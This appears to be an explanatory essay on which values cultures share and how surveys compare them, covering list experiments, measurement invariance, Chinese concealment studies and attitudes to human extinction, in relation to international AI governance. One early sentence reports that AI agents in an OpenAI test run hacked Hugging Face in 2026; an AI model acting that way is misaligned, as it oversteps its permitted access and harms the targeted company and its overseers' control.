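# Which Values Different Cultures Share, and What That Means for Governing Advanced AI

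## What it means for states to share a value

Psychologists, sociologists and political scientists have spent decades comparing what people in different countries judge good and bad. These comparisons are now useful for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that can do much of the intellectual work people do and may come to do it better. A few states are home to companies building such systems, but the effects cross borders, and governments have begun to discuss common rules. Rules are easier to agree on, and probably easier to keep, where the parties care about the same things. Avoiding human extinction is an obvious candidate for a shared value, while liberal democracy and egalitarianism have both defenders and opponents in many countries.

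A *value* is a standard people use to judge some actions or outcomes better than others, and to choose when they cannot have everything they want. *Human extinction* is the death of every human being, with no descendants left. It differs from an ordinary catastrophe, which many people would survive, and from a permanent loss of human control over AI, which could leave everyone alive. *Liberal democracy* combines competitive elections with civil liberties, independent courts and limits on those in power. *Egalitarianism* is the view that people should be equal in some respect, such as income, opportunity, status or political power, though egalitarians disagree a good deal about which.

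At the end of 2026 the states that matter most are the United States, home of OpenAI and Anthropic, and China, home of DeepSeek. Britain, where the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind is based, belongs to a smaller group behind them, and France wants to join that group. President Emmanuel Macron told the United Nations in September that France intends to take part in the race to build the most capable ("frontier") models, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). States are discussing common rules partly because AI agents in an OpenAI test run hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. In September, 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. The United States, China, Britain and France are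 not among the signatories, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. The United States and China have opened their own dialogue, and Britain wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027.

### One declaration, two policies

Suppose two governments both declare that AI must never end humanity, but one wants every country to halt work on systems more capable than people, while the other keeps building them. We can't tell from the declarations alone or the policies alone whether the governments share a value, because they may differ in whether they endorse it, how much priority they give it, how they interpret it, or what they believe about the facts.

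*Endorsement* means saying that something is good or right, without saying what one would give up for it. A government building advanced AI may declare that it values human survival and not mean it. Making the declaration requires no sacrifice, and hardly any government would refuse, so an outsider learns very little from it.

*Priority* is how a value ranks against others when they conflict. A government can sincerely want humanity to survive and still put more weight on prosperity or on staying ahead of a rival. Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* quoted a September post in which US President Donald Trump wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" He also promised to keep the American lead over China.

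*Interpretation* is what a person or government takes a value word to require. The phrase "human control", for example, can be interpreted broadly or narrowly. After Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen in November, Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) printed both sides' accounts. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement that humans should take part in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, without limiting this to military matters. A reader could take these accounts as describing one agreement or two different wishes. The meaning of "superintelligence" also differs between groups. The Trump administration now uses the word for AI in general, whereas campaigners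 who want to ban superintelligence mean systems that surpass people across most fields.

*Factual belief* concerns how the world is, including whether AI is dangerous and what a halt would achieve. Trump told the United Nations that those who once predicted death from global warming "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all" (Gulf News, *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*). Britain's government sees more danger. Its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, thinks AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

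A small calculation shows why these differences are hard to tell apart from outside. Let *p* be the amount by which a halt would lower the probability of extinction, *E* how bad a government considers extinction, and *L* how bad it considers the losses from halting, including lost growth and a lost lead. A government that weighs these up will favour a halt when *p* × *E* is greater than *L*. Suppose two governments both rate extinction as 1,000 times worse than the losses from halting. If the first believes a halt would cut the risk by one percentage point, the benefit is 0.01 × 1,000, or ten times the losses, and it wants the halt. If the second believes the cut would be a hundredth of a percentage point, the benefit is a tenth of the losses and it builds, even though its values are identical to the first's. If the second government instead shared the first's belief but rated extinction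 as only 50 times worse than the losses, the benefit would be half the losses and it would still build, this time because its priorities differ.

The calculation helps keep the three quantities separate, although no cabinet decides by multiplying them and many people would deny that extinction has a finite badness at all. It also shows that *p* depends on what other countries do. If one state stops while its rival continues, the danger may hardly fall, so a government could reject a unilateral halt but welcome a joint one without any change in its values.

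Calls for an outright halt have so far come mainly from legislators and campaigners. During the UN meetings, the head of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked every country to stop work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026). In Congress that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). Both bills went to committee, and neither has become law. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked their prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence, but his government answered that this was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence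 ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). About ten weeks later, Burnham himself warned of a "tipping point". Leaders can evidently be alarmed about AI without supporting a halt. The 22 who signed the September call asked for tests, incident reports and perhaps an international institution, but did not mention stopping.

It matters which of the four differences lies behind a dispute because each needs a different remedy. Better evidence about what AI systems do could bring beliefs closer. It would do little to move a government that accepts the danger but fears its rival more, because that government would need some assurance that the rival was stopping too. Careful drafting can deal with a difference of interpretation, or hide it. If one party does not endorse the value at all, negotiators can appeal only to interests.

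### Cultures and states

A culture is a set of values and practices that the members of a group learn from one another. Oklahoma State University's *Beliefs, Values, and Cultural Universals* summarises a theory that the anthropologists Kluckhohn and Strodtbeck proposed in 1961. They argued that all peoples must settle how they see human nature, the natural world, time, activity and social relations, and that they choose among a few possible answers. This would explain why cultures share some values and disagree about others. People learn most of their basic values early, from family, neighbourhood and school, according to BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture*, which treats nationality and gender as the most decisive influences. But families and schools also pass on the values of a class, a region or a religion, so people in the same nation learn different values as well as shared ones.

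People within the same country differ a great deal in their values. Researchers can split the variation in people's answers into differences between country averages and differences among individuals within each country. *Differences in work values* (2014) put about 85% of the variation within countries. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) arrived at roughly 80% in *Does Country Equate with Culture?* and objected to using "country" and "culture" interchangeably. Both estimates concern work-related values, and the share could well be different for religion or democracy. Ralston and colleagues list age, gender, region and migration among the sources of variation within a society.

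Countries still matter even when most of the variation in a value lies inside them. Suppose 85% of the variation lies inside countries and answers follow a bell curve with the same spread everywhere. If one country's average is one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above the mean of all countries and another's is one below, a random person from the lower-scoring country will score higher than a random person from the other about 28 times in 100. Yet roughly two-thirds of people in the higher-scoring country are above the international mean, compared with one-third in the lower-scoring one. Two populations that overlap heavily can therefore still produce opposite majorities in elections.

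An average can also hide how divided a country is. If half the people are strongly for something and half strongly against it, the average is the same as in a country where everybody is lukewarm. For similar reasons, Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke argue that researchers should look at the whole distribution of values in a culture instead of relying on its average member. This matters for treaties because a lukewarm public may let its government sign almost anything, while a divided public may reverse that decision after the next election.

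A state differs from a culture in having a territory, a government and the power to sign agreements. A state usually contains several cultures, and a single culture may extend across many states.

### Whose agreement counts

A claim that "China" or "the United States" holds a value may be about the public, elites such as officials and business leaders, the government, or the companies that build AI. Only governments can sign treaties, but companies decide from week to week what to train, and the public has to live with the results.

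In a democracy, voters can remove a government, legislators can reject its bills, and courts can overrule it. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, adds researchers, journalists, civil society groups and local communities to those who shape American AI policy. An American president also needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a formal treaty, but not to open a dialogue or make a political promise. These pressures limit a government more than they direct it. Voters choose between candidates on dozens of issues at once, and a majority that cares about AI safety may care more about prices. Neither the British letter nor the bills in Congress changed what the executive was doing.

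In China, people have much weaker means of holding the government to their values. According to Wang, experts may advise and citizens may complain online within limits set by the state, but no independent organisations can turn those complaints into pressure. Lao Dongyan, a law professor who criticised facial recognition and a planned national cyber-identity system, had her posts deleted and her account suspended. The authorities do respond to some worries, but they decide when to act and can stop when they like. A court ruled that a company could not dismiss a man on the ground that AI had taken his job, and regulators restrict chatbots that foster emotional dependency.

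Wang therefore warns against treating the public's silence as consent. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of Chinese respondents said that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Censorship makes the Chinese figure hard to interpret, because respondents may not have encountered arguments against AI or may hide their doubts for fear of reprisal. Wang, a human rights researcher and advocate, documents this pressure well but does not measure how many Chinese people privately object to AI. Even after correcting for the pressure, enthusiasm for AI could still be much higher in China than in America.

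The Chinese leadership's wishes are the ones that matter for reaching an agreement, and Wang expects the leadership to negotiate from a more unified position than Washington. Such an agreement would not necessarily be legitimate. She argues that negotiators who treat Beijing's priorities as the whole of China's concerns strengthen the system that silences everyone else. It is also uncertain how long the agreement would last, because an American election could undo a commitment and a Chinese leader who changed his mind would meet little public resistance.

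In the United States, developers have to be considered separately from the government. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly advise on how the world should govern their products, and they briefed the UN Security Council in September. Chinese founders mostly keep quiet. According to Wang, they understand that the state decides what AI is for. They were reminded of this recently, when executives of the AI company Manus could not leave the country while officials investigated its sale to Meta.

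### Values for building AI and values for the world it helps to create

Some of the disputed values concern how people develop AI, such as whether they test a model before release, let outsiders examine it, report accidents and keep the ability to intervene. Others concern the world AI helps create, including who becomes rich, who governs and whether humanity survives. The September call includes both kinds. Its three requests are about testing, common standards and a possible institution, but its signatories also want to avoid widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, devoted his UN speech to the second kind, warning that AI would deepen inequality unless countries prepared for it.

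Agreement on conduct looks easier to reach. Two governments with opposite views of elections would both suffer if an AI system escaped its operators, and both would gain from hearing about an accident early. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that American and Chinese officials expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models and had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. He also cautioned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

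The separation is not clean, because a test needs a standard of harm. Chinese law requires generative AI providers to uphold "core socialist values", and Wang counts ideological control and regime security as central to what Beijing means by AI safety. American and Chinese testers might well agree on how to test whether a model evades its operators' commands, but they would not agree on whether a model that discusses the Tiananmen protests has failed. Democratic values create the same problem for Burnham's proposals. Three of his four guardrails deal with control, openness and independent checks, which many kinds of government could accept. But according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he also said that elected governments must shape AI's future, which a one-party state could hardly endorse in the sense he intended.

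## How surveys compare values between countries

Researchers mostly study what people in different countries value by asking them, or by giving them choices and recording what they pick. The method determines whether researchers learn which values people endorse, how people rank them, or what people take them to mean. The same answer can also reflect different attitudes in different places, which makes comparing people across countries harder than comparing neighbours.

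### Ratings, rankings and choices

On a *rating scale*, people mark how much they agree with a statement, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. Researchers used one in a seven-country study of duties to future people. Ratings are quick and cheap to collect, and they measure endorsement. But a respondent can give top marks to liberty, equality, growth and safety, so researchers can learn little from her ratings about which she would give up for the others.

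*Rankings* and *forced choices* make people put values in order, or choose one of two, and so reveal their priorities. But rankings don't show how much each value matters. Someone who thinks survival matters vastly more than growth will give the same ranking as someone who thinks it matters slightly more, or someone who cares little about either. A forced choice can also impose a conflict that the respondent doesn't see. Someone who believes democracy is what makes countries rich has no good answer when asked whether she prefers democracy or prosperity.

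A *conjoint experiment* measures priority in finer detail. Suppose people choose between two imaginary AI treaties. Each treaty either includes foreign inspectors or doesn't, and costs the average household either $50 or $500 a year. A computer assigns these features at random, so treaties with inspectors are, on average, otherwise the same as treaties without them. If people pick 58% of the treaties with inspectors and 42% of those without, inspectors add 16 percentage points to a treaty's chance of being picked. If the higher price takes 16 points away, people on average treat inspectors as worth about $450 a year. Researchers have run a conjoint experiment on AI regulation in seven countries. The choices are hypothetical, though, and a feature can score well on average because a minority wants it badly, even if most people would mildly prefer to do without it.

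*Money-division experiments* use real money. A participant might divide $10 between herself and a stranger, which shows what she will pay to be fair, or between two strangers, which shows what she thinks is fair when she has nothing to gain. The experimenter can also set a rule that every dollar she takes from a richer stranger gives a poorer one only 50 cents. Her choice then shows how much total wealth she would sacrifice to make the two more equal. These experiments measure priority better than a questionnaire does, but the sums are small, and a person who shares $10 may still vote against a tax. No experiment can put human survival at stake, so evidence about how people rank extinction against other losses always comes from hypothetical questions.

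A *list experiment* measures endorsement of views that people may be afraid to state. Researchers split respondents at random into two groups. One group reads three harmless statements, and each person says how many she agrees with, but not which. The other group does the same with those three statements plus a sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 1.4 statements on average and the second with 2.1, the extra 0.7 must come from the sensitive statement, so about 70% of people agree with it. This privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, compared with about 2 points for a direct question to all 2,000.

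Researchers can't learn much from any of these methods about how people interpret a word. For that, they have to ask people what they take it to mean, as some have done with "democracy", or check which other views go with the answer. Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries*, combined nine international survey programmes and 23 national election studies, and compared people's social attitudes with where they placed themselves between left and right. In the United States, social conservatives tend to place themselves on the right (a correlation of 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect match). In Slovakia, they tend slightly towards the left (−0.20), because many people there still associate "left" with the former communist regime. A Slovak and an American who both call themselves left-wing may therefore disagree about most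 social questions.

### Same attitude, different answer

Psychologists divide answering a survey question into four steps, and people in different countries can differ at each one. People understand the question, recall relevant information, form a judgement and fit that judgement to the response scale. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) takes these steps from work by Tourangeau and colleagues.

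Translation can change how people understand a survey question. Survey teams often have a second translator put the questionnaire back into the original language to check whether its meaning has changed. This catches plain mistakes, but two words can be correct translations of each other and still carry different associations, as the words for "left" do in Slovakia and the United States.

Differences in the last step are easier to describe with a formula. Statisticians model an answer as

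x = τ + λη + ε

where *x* is the answer, η (eta) the person's true attitude, and λ (lambda) the *loading*, meaning how far the answer moves when the attitude moves by one unit. The baseline τ (tau) is the answer people in that country would give if their attitude were at zero. The error ε (epsilon) is random and roughly averages out over many respondents.

In an invented example, people in two countries rate, from 1 to 5, whether their government should accept slower growth to reduce the risk of human extinction. The true attitude averages 3 in both countries, and the loading is 0.5 in both. In the first country τ is 2.0, so the average answer is 2.0 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. In the second, where people think it polite to agree, τ is 2.5 and the average answer is 4.0. A newspaper would report that the second public cares more about survival, but the half-point gap comes entirely from politeness. A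 one-point difference in true attitude would produce a gap of the same size.

*Measurement invariance* is the condition that a question measures the same thing on the same scale in each country, which in the formula means that τ and λ are equal. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, regard its absence as a core problem for research that compares countries. It comes in degrees. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey on military AI, distinguishes four:

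- *Configural* invariance: the same questions group together in every country.
- *Metric* invariance: the loadings are equal as well, so researchers can compare how attitudes relate to one another.
- *Scalar* invariance: the baselines are also equal, so researchers can compare averages.
- *Strict* invariance: even the amount of random error is equal.

To test for scalar invariance, researchers fit a model in which each country has its own baselines, then force the baselines to be equal and see how much worse the model fits. By convention, they reject invariance if a standard index of fit, which runs from 0 to 1, falls by more than 0.01. In the military survey, it fell by 0.015 when the researchers treated support for military AI as a single attitude, and by 0.009 when they separated lethal from non-lethal uses. They therefore call their country averages approximate. *Building Resilience to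 Misinformation* (2026) did find scalar invariance for a scale of media literacy in the United States and Singapore, although it is more likely to hold between two rich countries than across nine or 68 countries.

The 68-country case concerns trust in scientists. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) reanalysed an earlier survey with a method that allows for unequal baselines, and some countries changed places in the ranking. Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the questions that best reveal a political attitude in one region also do so in others. The match was close for hostility to elites (a typical correlation of 0.91), but the correlation was only 0.28 for social liberalism, so they treat countries' positions on social liberalism as a rough order. They could not run the check on commitment to democracy because only eight of the relevant questions appear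 in all five of their regional groups.

*Measurement Invariance* describes exact invariance as particularly hard to establish, and few international comparisons would survive if researchers insisted on it. Welzel and colleagues have argued that concern about this is overstated and that imperfect questions can still support valid comparisons. Their argument seems right for large gaps. If baselines plausibly differ by half a point, a two-point gap between countries is mostly real, but a half-point gap may not reflect any difference in values.

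The test also misses some problems. It needs several questions about the same attitude, and surveys often include only one about extinction or AI. Any number of combinations of τ and η could produce an average answer of 4.0 to a single question. Even with several questions, the test only detects those that are out of line with the rest, so it can miss politeness that raises every answer by a similar amount.

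One habit that raises answers in this way is agreeing with every statement. Researchers can counter it by wording half the statements in the opposite direction. A respondent who agrees both that incomes should be more equal and that larger income differences are needed as incentives then scores in the middle rather than as an egalitarian. This works less well when people misread the reversed statements, which is a particular risk when translated statements contain negatives.

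### Centring

People also differ in which part of the scale they use. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), Japanese, Argentine and Italian listeners rated music that a model had composed to evoke sweet, sour, bitter and salty tastes. The Japanese listeners gave higher ratings than the other two groups but stayed nearer the middle of the scale. If people answered a values survey in the same way, Japanese respondents could appear to value everything more than the others do.

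The usual correction is *centring*, which subtracts a person's (or country's) average rating from each rating. Suppose one person rates survival 7, growth 6 and equality 5, and another rates them 5, 4 and 3. Their averages are 6 and 4, so after centring both have scores of +1, 0 and −1. These matching scores correctly show that the two have the same priorities if the second person merely avoids high numbers, but they hide a real difference if she cares less about all three values.

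Centred scores also depend on what else is in the questionnaire. If the first person also rates religious tradition, and gives it a 2, her average falls to 5 and her centred score for survival rises from +1 to +2, though her opinion of survival hasn't changed.

When the music researchers corrected for how people used the rating scale, the difference between the groups' overall ratings disappeared. This correction, called centring, gives everybody the same average whatever they heard, so the disappearance is little evidence about whether the groups really differed. The differences in the pattern of ratings are more informative, because they survived almost unchanged. Argentine listeners, for instance, still tended to hear the "sour" music as bitter and the "bitter" music as sour. For values, centring can show whether Americans and Chinese put survival above growth, but not whether either public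 cares enough about survival to accept a costly treaty.

A habit of choosing middle answers can also make a country's opinions look more uniform than they are. Israel and South Korea have nearly the same average on social liberalism in Ibrahim and colleagues' data, but Israeli opinion is more than two and a half times as spread out. The researchers corrected for the number of questions people had answered and the number of surveys covering each country, and concluded that the remaining difference is real disagreement. Most of it may be, but if South Koreans are more reluctant to tick "strongly agree", part of the gap comes from how people use the scale.

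### Comparison with neighbours

People answer some questions by comparing themselves with those around them. A woman in a very equal town may call her concern for equality average, while a man in a very unequal city calls himself a strong egalitarian, even though she would support higher taxes than he would. When people across whole countries answer this way, real differences between the countries shrink or even change direction. Centring the scores does not correct this, because the man and the woman may use the response scale in the same way on other questions.

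Researchers can reduce differences in how people interpret questions and rating scales by asking concrete questions. For example, they can ask how large the pay gap between a manager and a cleaner should be instead of whether someone is "concerned" about inequality. They can also use *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of fictional people that all respondents rate on the scale they use for themselves. If Chinese respondents rate a character 4 and American respondents rate him 3, the researcher knows that the two groups use the numbers differently and can adjust for it.

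The adjustment can be large. Gary King and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2004, asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in what their government did. Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexican respondents, but the order reversed once the researchers compared each person's answer with that person's ratings of the fictional characters. The method assumes that people judge the characters by the standard they apply to themselves, and that they all picture the same character from each description. It also makes the questionnaire longer, which is probably why most surveys of values leave it out.

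### Who takes part

The margin of error quoted in a news report covers only the error that comes from choosing people at random. For a random sample of 1,000 people, it is about three percentage points either way. It doesn't include the error from missing people whom the researchers had no chance of reaching, which is often the bigger problem in international surveys.

Many recent studies recruit from online panels, whose members are paid to answer questionnaires. In China, these panels over-represent young, educated and urban people, sometimes even when researchers set quotas to match the population. Indian panels very probably do the same, since poorer and rural Indians are less likely to be online. Suppose 70% of a country's graduates want strict AI rules, and 40% of everyone else does. If graduates make up a fifth of adults, 46% of all adults want strict rules. If graduates make up 70%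 of the panel, the survey result will be 61%. Interviewing ten times as many panel members would reduce the random error but not this 15-point bias.

Researchers can give extra weight to groups that are underrepresented in a sample. But a farmer who has joined an online panel may have little in common with farmers who haven't, and giving her answers more weight doesn't correct for that. Large survey organisations choose their samples more carefully. Pew Research Center's *Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World* relied mostly on national samples, surveyed by telephone, in person or online depending on the country, and its American respondents came from a panel of randomly selected adults.

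Even careful surveys of one country can disagree. Ibrahim and colleagues found that Icelanders in the national election study and those in the European Social Survey differed by 0.78 standard deviations on the same scale, which is larger than many differences between countries. Differences in sampling, questions, year and interview method may all have contributed.

### Concealment

People living under an authoritarian government may also choose the safe answer. According to *Making the List*, 94.6% of Chinese respondents told the World Values Survey in 2018 that they had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of trust in the national government. Carter, Carter and Schick, three political scientists, ran two online surveys in June and November 2020 to test how honest such answers are. Each had about 2,000 respondents, with quotas for age, gender, income and province. The researchers asked directly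 about support for Xi Jinping, the government and the political system, then put the same statements into list experiments.

| Statement | Agree when asked directly | Agree in the list experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | about 95% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people | 90–94% | about 65% |
| China's system of government is best | 85–89% | just over 50% |

On average, people overstated their support by more than 25 points when asked directly (the paper gives 28.5 in one place and 25.5 in another). Only 8% of those who openly said they would not join a protest gave fear as the reason, but in the list experiment nearly 40% of all respondents agreed that fear kept them from protesting. When asked directly, members of ethnic minorities declared more support for Xi than the Han majority did, but in the list experiment Han support was about 20 points higher,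 presumably because minorities have more to fear from an honest answer.

Carter, Carter and Schick treat their estimates as upper limits, since some respondents may have worried about surveillance even when answering through the list. But the estimates could also be too low. Suppose 30% of respondents tick "agree" without reading and then guess at the lists. Random guesses average 1.5 on a list of three statements and 2 on a list of four, a difference that looks like 50% support. If 90% of the attentive respondents support the government, the direct question will show 93% support and the list experiment 78%, a gap of 15 points even though nobody lied. To guard against this, the researchers dropped the fastest and slowest tenth of respondents, and they report much the same results after excluding other inattentive people. Carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the gap they found, though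 it could explain some.

Other list experiments in China have had varying results. Tang, who placed one in the World Values Survey of 2012–13, found that direct questions understated distrust by only 4 points. Carter, Carter and Schick think his design gave respondents too little privacy. Outsiders could have checked whether some of the harmless statements were true of a respondent, such as whether they attended a sports match every week, and interviewers elsewhere have seen people count statements on their fingers. Hickel, in *Support for government in China*, collects later estimates of trust in or support for the national leadership, which range from 62% to 77%. So a clear majority of Chinese people probably support the central government, though fewer than direct questions suggest. Concealment also varies between autocracies. In Russia, a similar experiment lowered the estimate of support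 for Vladimir Putin only from 87% to about 80%.

People who want to use Chinese survey data on values can argue that these are the most sensitive questions anyone could ask in China, and that respondents have less reason to lie about apolitical ones. A list experiment in Beijing provides some evidence for this, since people censored themselves most on fundamental political issues and were more open about economic ones. Carter, Carter and Schick's explanation also supports the argument, because they expect people to conceal their views when answers aren't anonymous and the government's preferred answer is known. By that standard, a question about whether human extinction would be bad is fairly safe, but one about whether elections matter is not. A question about the benefits of AI is somewhere in between, since the Chinese state promotes the technology and limits criticism of it.

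### Careless answers

Online respondents who rush through a survey can produce startling results, particularly on strange questions. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, which included a question about what share of all people deserve unbearable pain forever. A reader of the supplementary tables noticed that a quarter of the Chinese respondents had apparently answered 58% or more, and suspected a mistake. The table covered nearly all participants, including people who had failed the attention checks. Once the researchers removed inattentive respondents, a quarter of the remaining Chinese respondents had answered 10% or more.

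The final sample included only the 1,084 of 3,082 respondents who passed both attention checks, said they had answered honestly, gave a plausible age and avoided contradictions, such as saying that 80% of humanity deserves extreme happiness and 60% deserves endless pain. In Pakistan, just 13% passed. Such strict filtering improves the answers but changes the sample, because people who read every question carefully may differ from their compatriots in other ways too.

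The researchers also checked whether people's answers were consistent. In the British and American samples, 18–20% agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it for the evil, compared with 51–57% in Pakistan, China, Turkey and Saudi Arabia. The gap narrowed when the researchers counted only those who also chose "forever" when asked how long the worst people should suffer, and who said that at least 1% of humanity deserves it. The figures fell to 19–25% in China, Turkey and Saudi Arabia, and to 11–14% in Pakistan, the same range as in the United States and Britain.

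Random clicking can't account for the remaining endorsements, since somebody who answered all three questions at random would meet the conditions only about 4% of the time. Someone inclined to agree and to pick extreme options would meet them much more easily, and that inclination may well vary between countries. The survey also recruited its British and American respondents through one panel company, Prolific, and those in the other four countries through another, Positly. The choice of company can matter a great deal. On Prolific, 39% of Americans called themselves atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14% on Positly. The survey is decent evidence that a minority in each of the six countries endorses eternal punishment, at least on a questionnaire, but weak evidence that the minority is larger in China than in the United States.

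## Avoiding human extinction

People who agree that humanity should avoid extinction may still disagree about how bad it would be and how much to give up to prevent it. One person may think only that extinction would be bad. Another may think it far worse than a catastrophe that killed most people but left enough survivors to rebuild. A third may want governments to prioritize preventing extinction over every other goal, and to accept heavy losses to make a small risk slightly smaller.

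### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit offered a way to tell whether someone thinks extinction is uniquely bad. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people would rank these in that order, from best to worst. Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between the first and second or between the second and third. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because survivors could rebuild and humanity could go on for a very long time. He expected most people to disagree.

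Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this in a series of studies with about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because "peace" has pleasant associations, and didn't say what the catastrophe was. They also lowered the smaller death toll to 80%, so that recovery would seem plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. More than four-fifths of those who read this plain version ranked no catastrophe first and everyone's death last, and those participants then said which difference was greater. Other participants read versions altered to find out why people answer as they do.

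| Version | Britain: extinction uniquely bad | United States: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people (plain version) | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| Plain version, with a reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity has a very long and happy future unless everyone dies | 77% | 67% |

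Parfit was right about most people. Schubert and colleagues think participants focused on the victims, and that 80% of humanity dying is already so terrible that the last 20% seems to add less. People presumably feel less for individual zebras, and nobody dies in the sterility version, so in both cases the end of the species stands out more. The American results support this explanation less well, since responses to the sterility and plain versions didn't differ significantly.

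Simple arithmetic shows how little weight most participants gave to the future. The world has about 8 billion people, so the difference between no catastrophe and the smaller catastrophe is 6.4 billion deaths. The difference between the two catastrophes is 1.6 billion deaths plus the loss of everyone who would have lived later. If future lives count as much as present ones, the second difference is larger, and extinction is uniquely bad, if the survivors and their descendants would have more than 4.8 billion children. Even at a fifth of today's annual births, they would reach that number in less than two centuries. Anyone who gives the majority answer must therefore discount future lives heavily, expect few of them, or not have thought about them.

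Many participants evidently hadn't thought about the long-term consequences of extinction, because a short reminder to consider them doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert concludes in a blog post, also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, that people's views on the subject are unstable. The version of the question that described a happy future gives less insight into what people believe now, because it told them how good the future would be. Another group of Americans expected the future to be only about as good as the present. People who expected a better future thought losing it would be worse.

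The researchers also questioned 71 people who considered reducing the risk of extinction the most important cause. These respondents were recruited partly through the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Of those who read the plain version and ranked the outcomes as expected, 86% found extinction uniquely bad. This suggests that the question measures a view people act on, though many of the respondents had probably read Parfit's argument and knew which answer he favoured.

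People may value humanity's continuation even when it makes nobody happier. In a conference poster, *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people to compare a billion people living at a time for 300 years with a million living at a time for 300,000 years. The total amount of life and happiness was the same, but people preferred the longer history. This is hard to explain if they care only about the victims of extinction. They may give weight to the length of history only when it is pointed out to them.

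Many rules about dangerous technology make sense whether or not extinction is uniquely bad. A rule that makes a worldwide disaster less likely is worth having whether the disaster would kill 80% of people or all of them. The disagreement matters when the risk is small and the precaution is burdensome, because the loss of all future generations can then justify the precaution even if the loss of present lives alone would not. We also can't infer from the British and American answers how people in China would see it.

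### Bad, but not the top priority

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 2,147 people between 2022 and 2024, four in the United States and one in China. Participants judged whether extinction would be good, bad or neither, how likely it was this century, and how likely it would have to be before preventing it became "the very highest priority of governments and society in general".

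| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 185 | 143 |
| Extinction would be bad | 69% | 70% |
| Extinction would be good | 7% | 9% |
| Median estimate of its probability | 5% | 15% |
| Median probability needed for top priority | 30% | 40% |
| People whose own estimate fell short of the probability they required | 71% | 64% |

The median Chinese estimate of the likelihood of extinction was three times the American one, although the researchers had expected it to be lower. Answers varied so much within each country that the difference could be due to chance. Participants in both countries agreed that extinction would be bad, but that it was not yet likely enough to be the top priority.

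The Chinese sample was small and far from typical. It came from an online panel, the average age was 35, and 59 of the 202 people recruited failed an attention check, which left 143. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 8 points on the share who call extinction bad. The Americans answered in July 2022 and the Chinese in February 2023, before most of the recent advances in AI. The questions covered extinction from any cause, so the estimates are weak evidence of what people think about AI in particular.

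Many experts find a requirement of 30% absurdly high because they reason in terms of *expected value* (how good or bad an outcome is, multiplied by its probability), so even a small chance of extinction can outweigh any ordinary problem. But a 5% chance of losing 8 billion people over the next hundred years amounts to 400 million expected deaths, or 4 million a year, compared with about 60 million deaths a year from all causes. Someone who cares only about people alive at the time could believe in a 5% risk and still sensibly put healthcare first, provided that better healthcare would save more lives for the same money. If she also counts the generations who would never exist, 5% looks like more than enough to put preventing extinction first. The choice of priority therefore depends partly on the question Parfit asked.

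Coleman and colleagues tried to change people's priorities in a study of 1,000 Americans. Half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million people, and said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. This made the stakes of extinction clearer. When they were then asked how likely extinction would have to be to become the top priority, their median answer was 9.5%, compared with 20% in the other half. But when they had to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare and education, they gave no more to preventing extinction than the others did.

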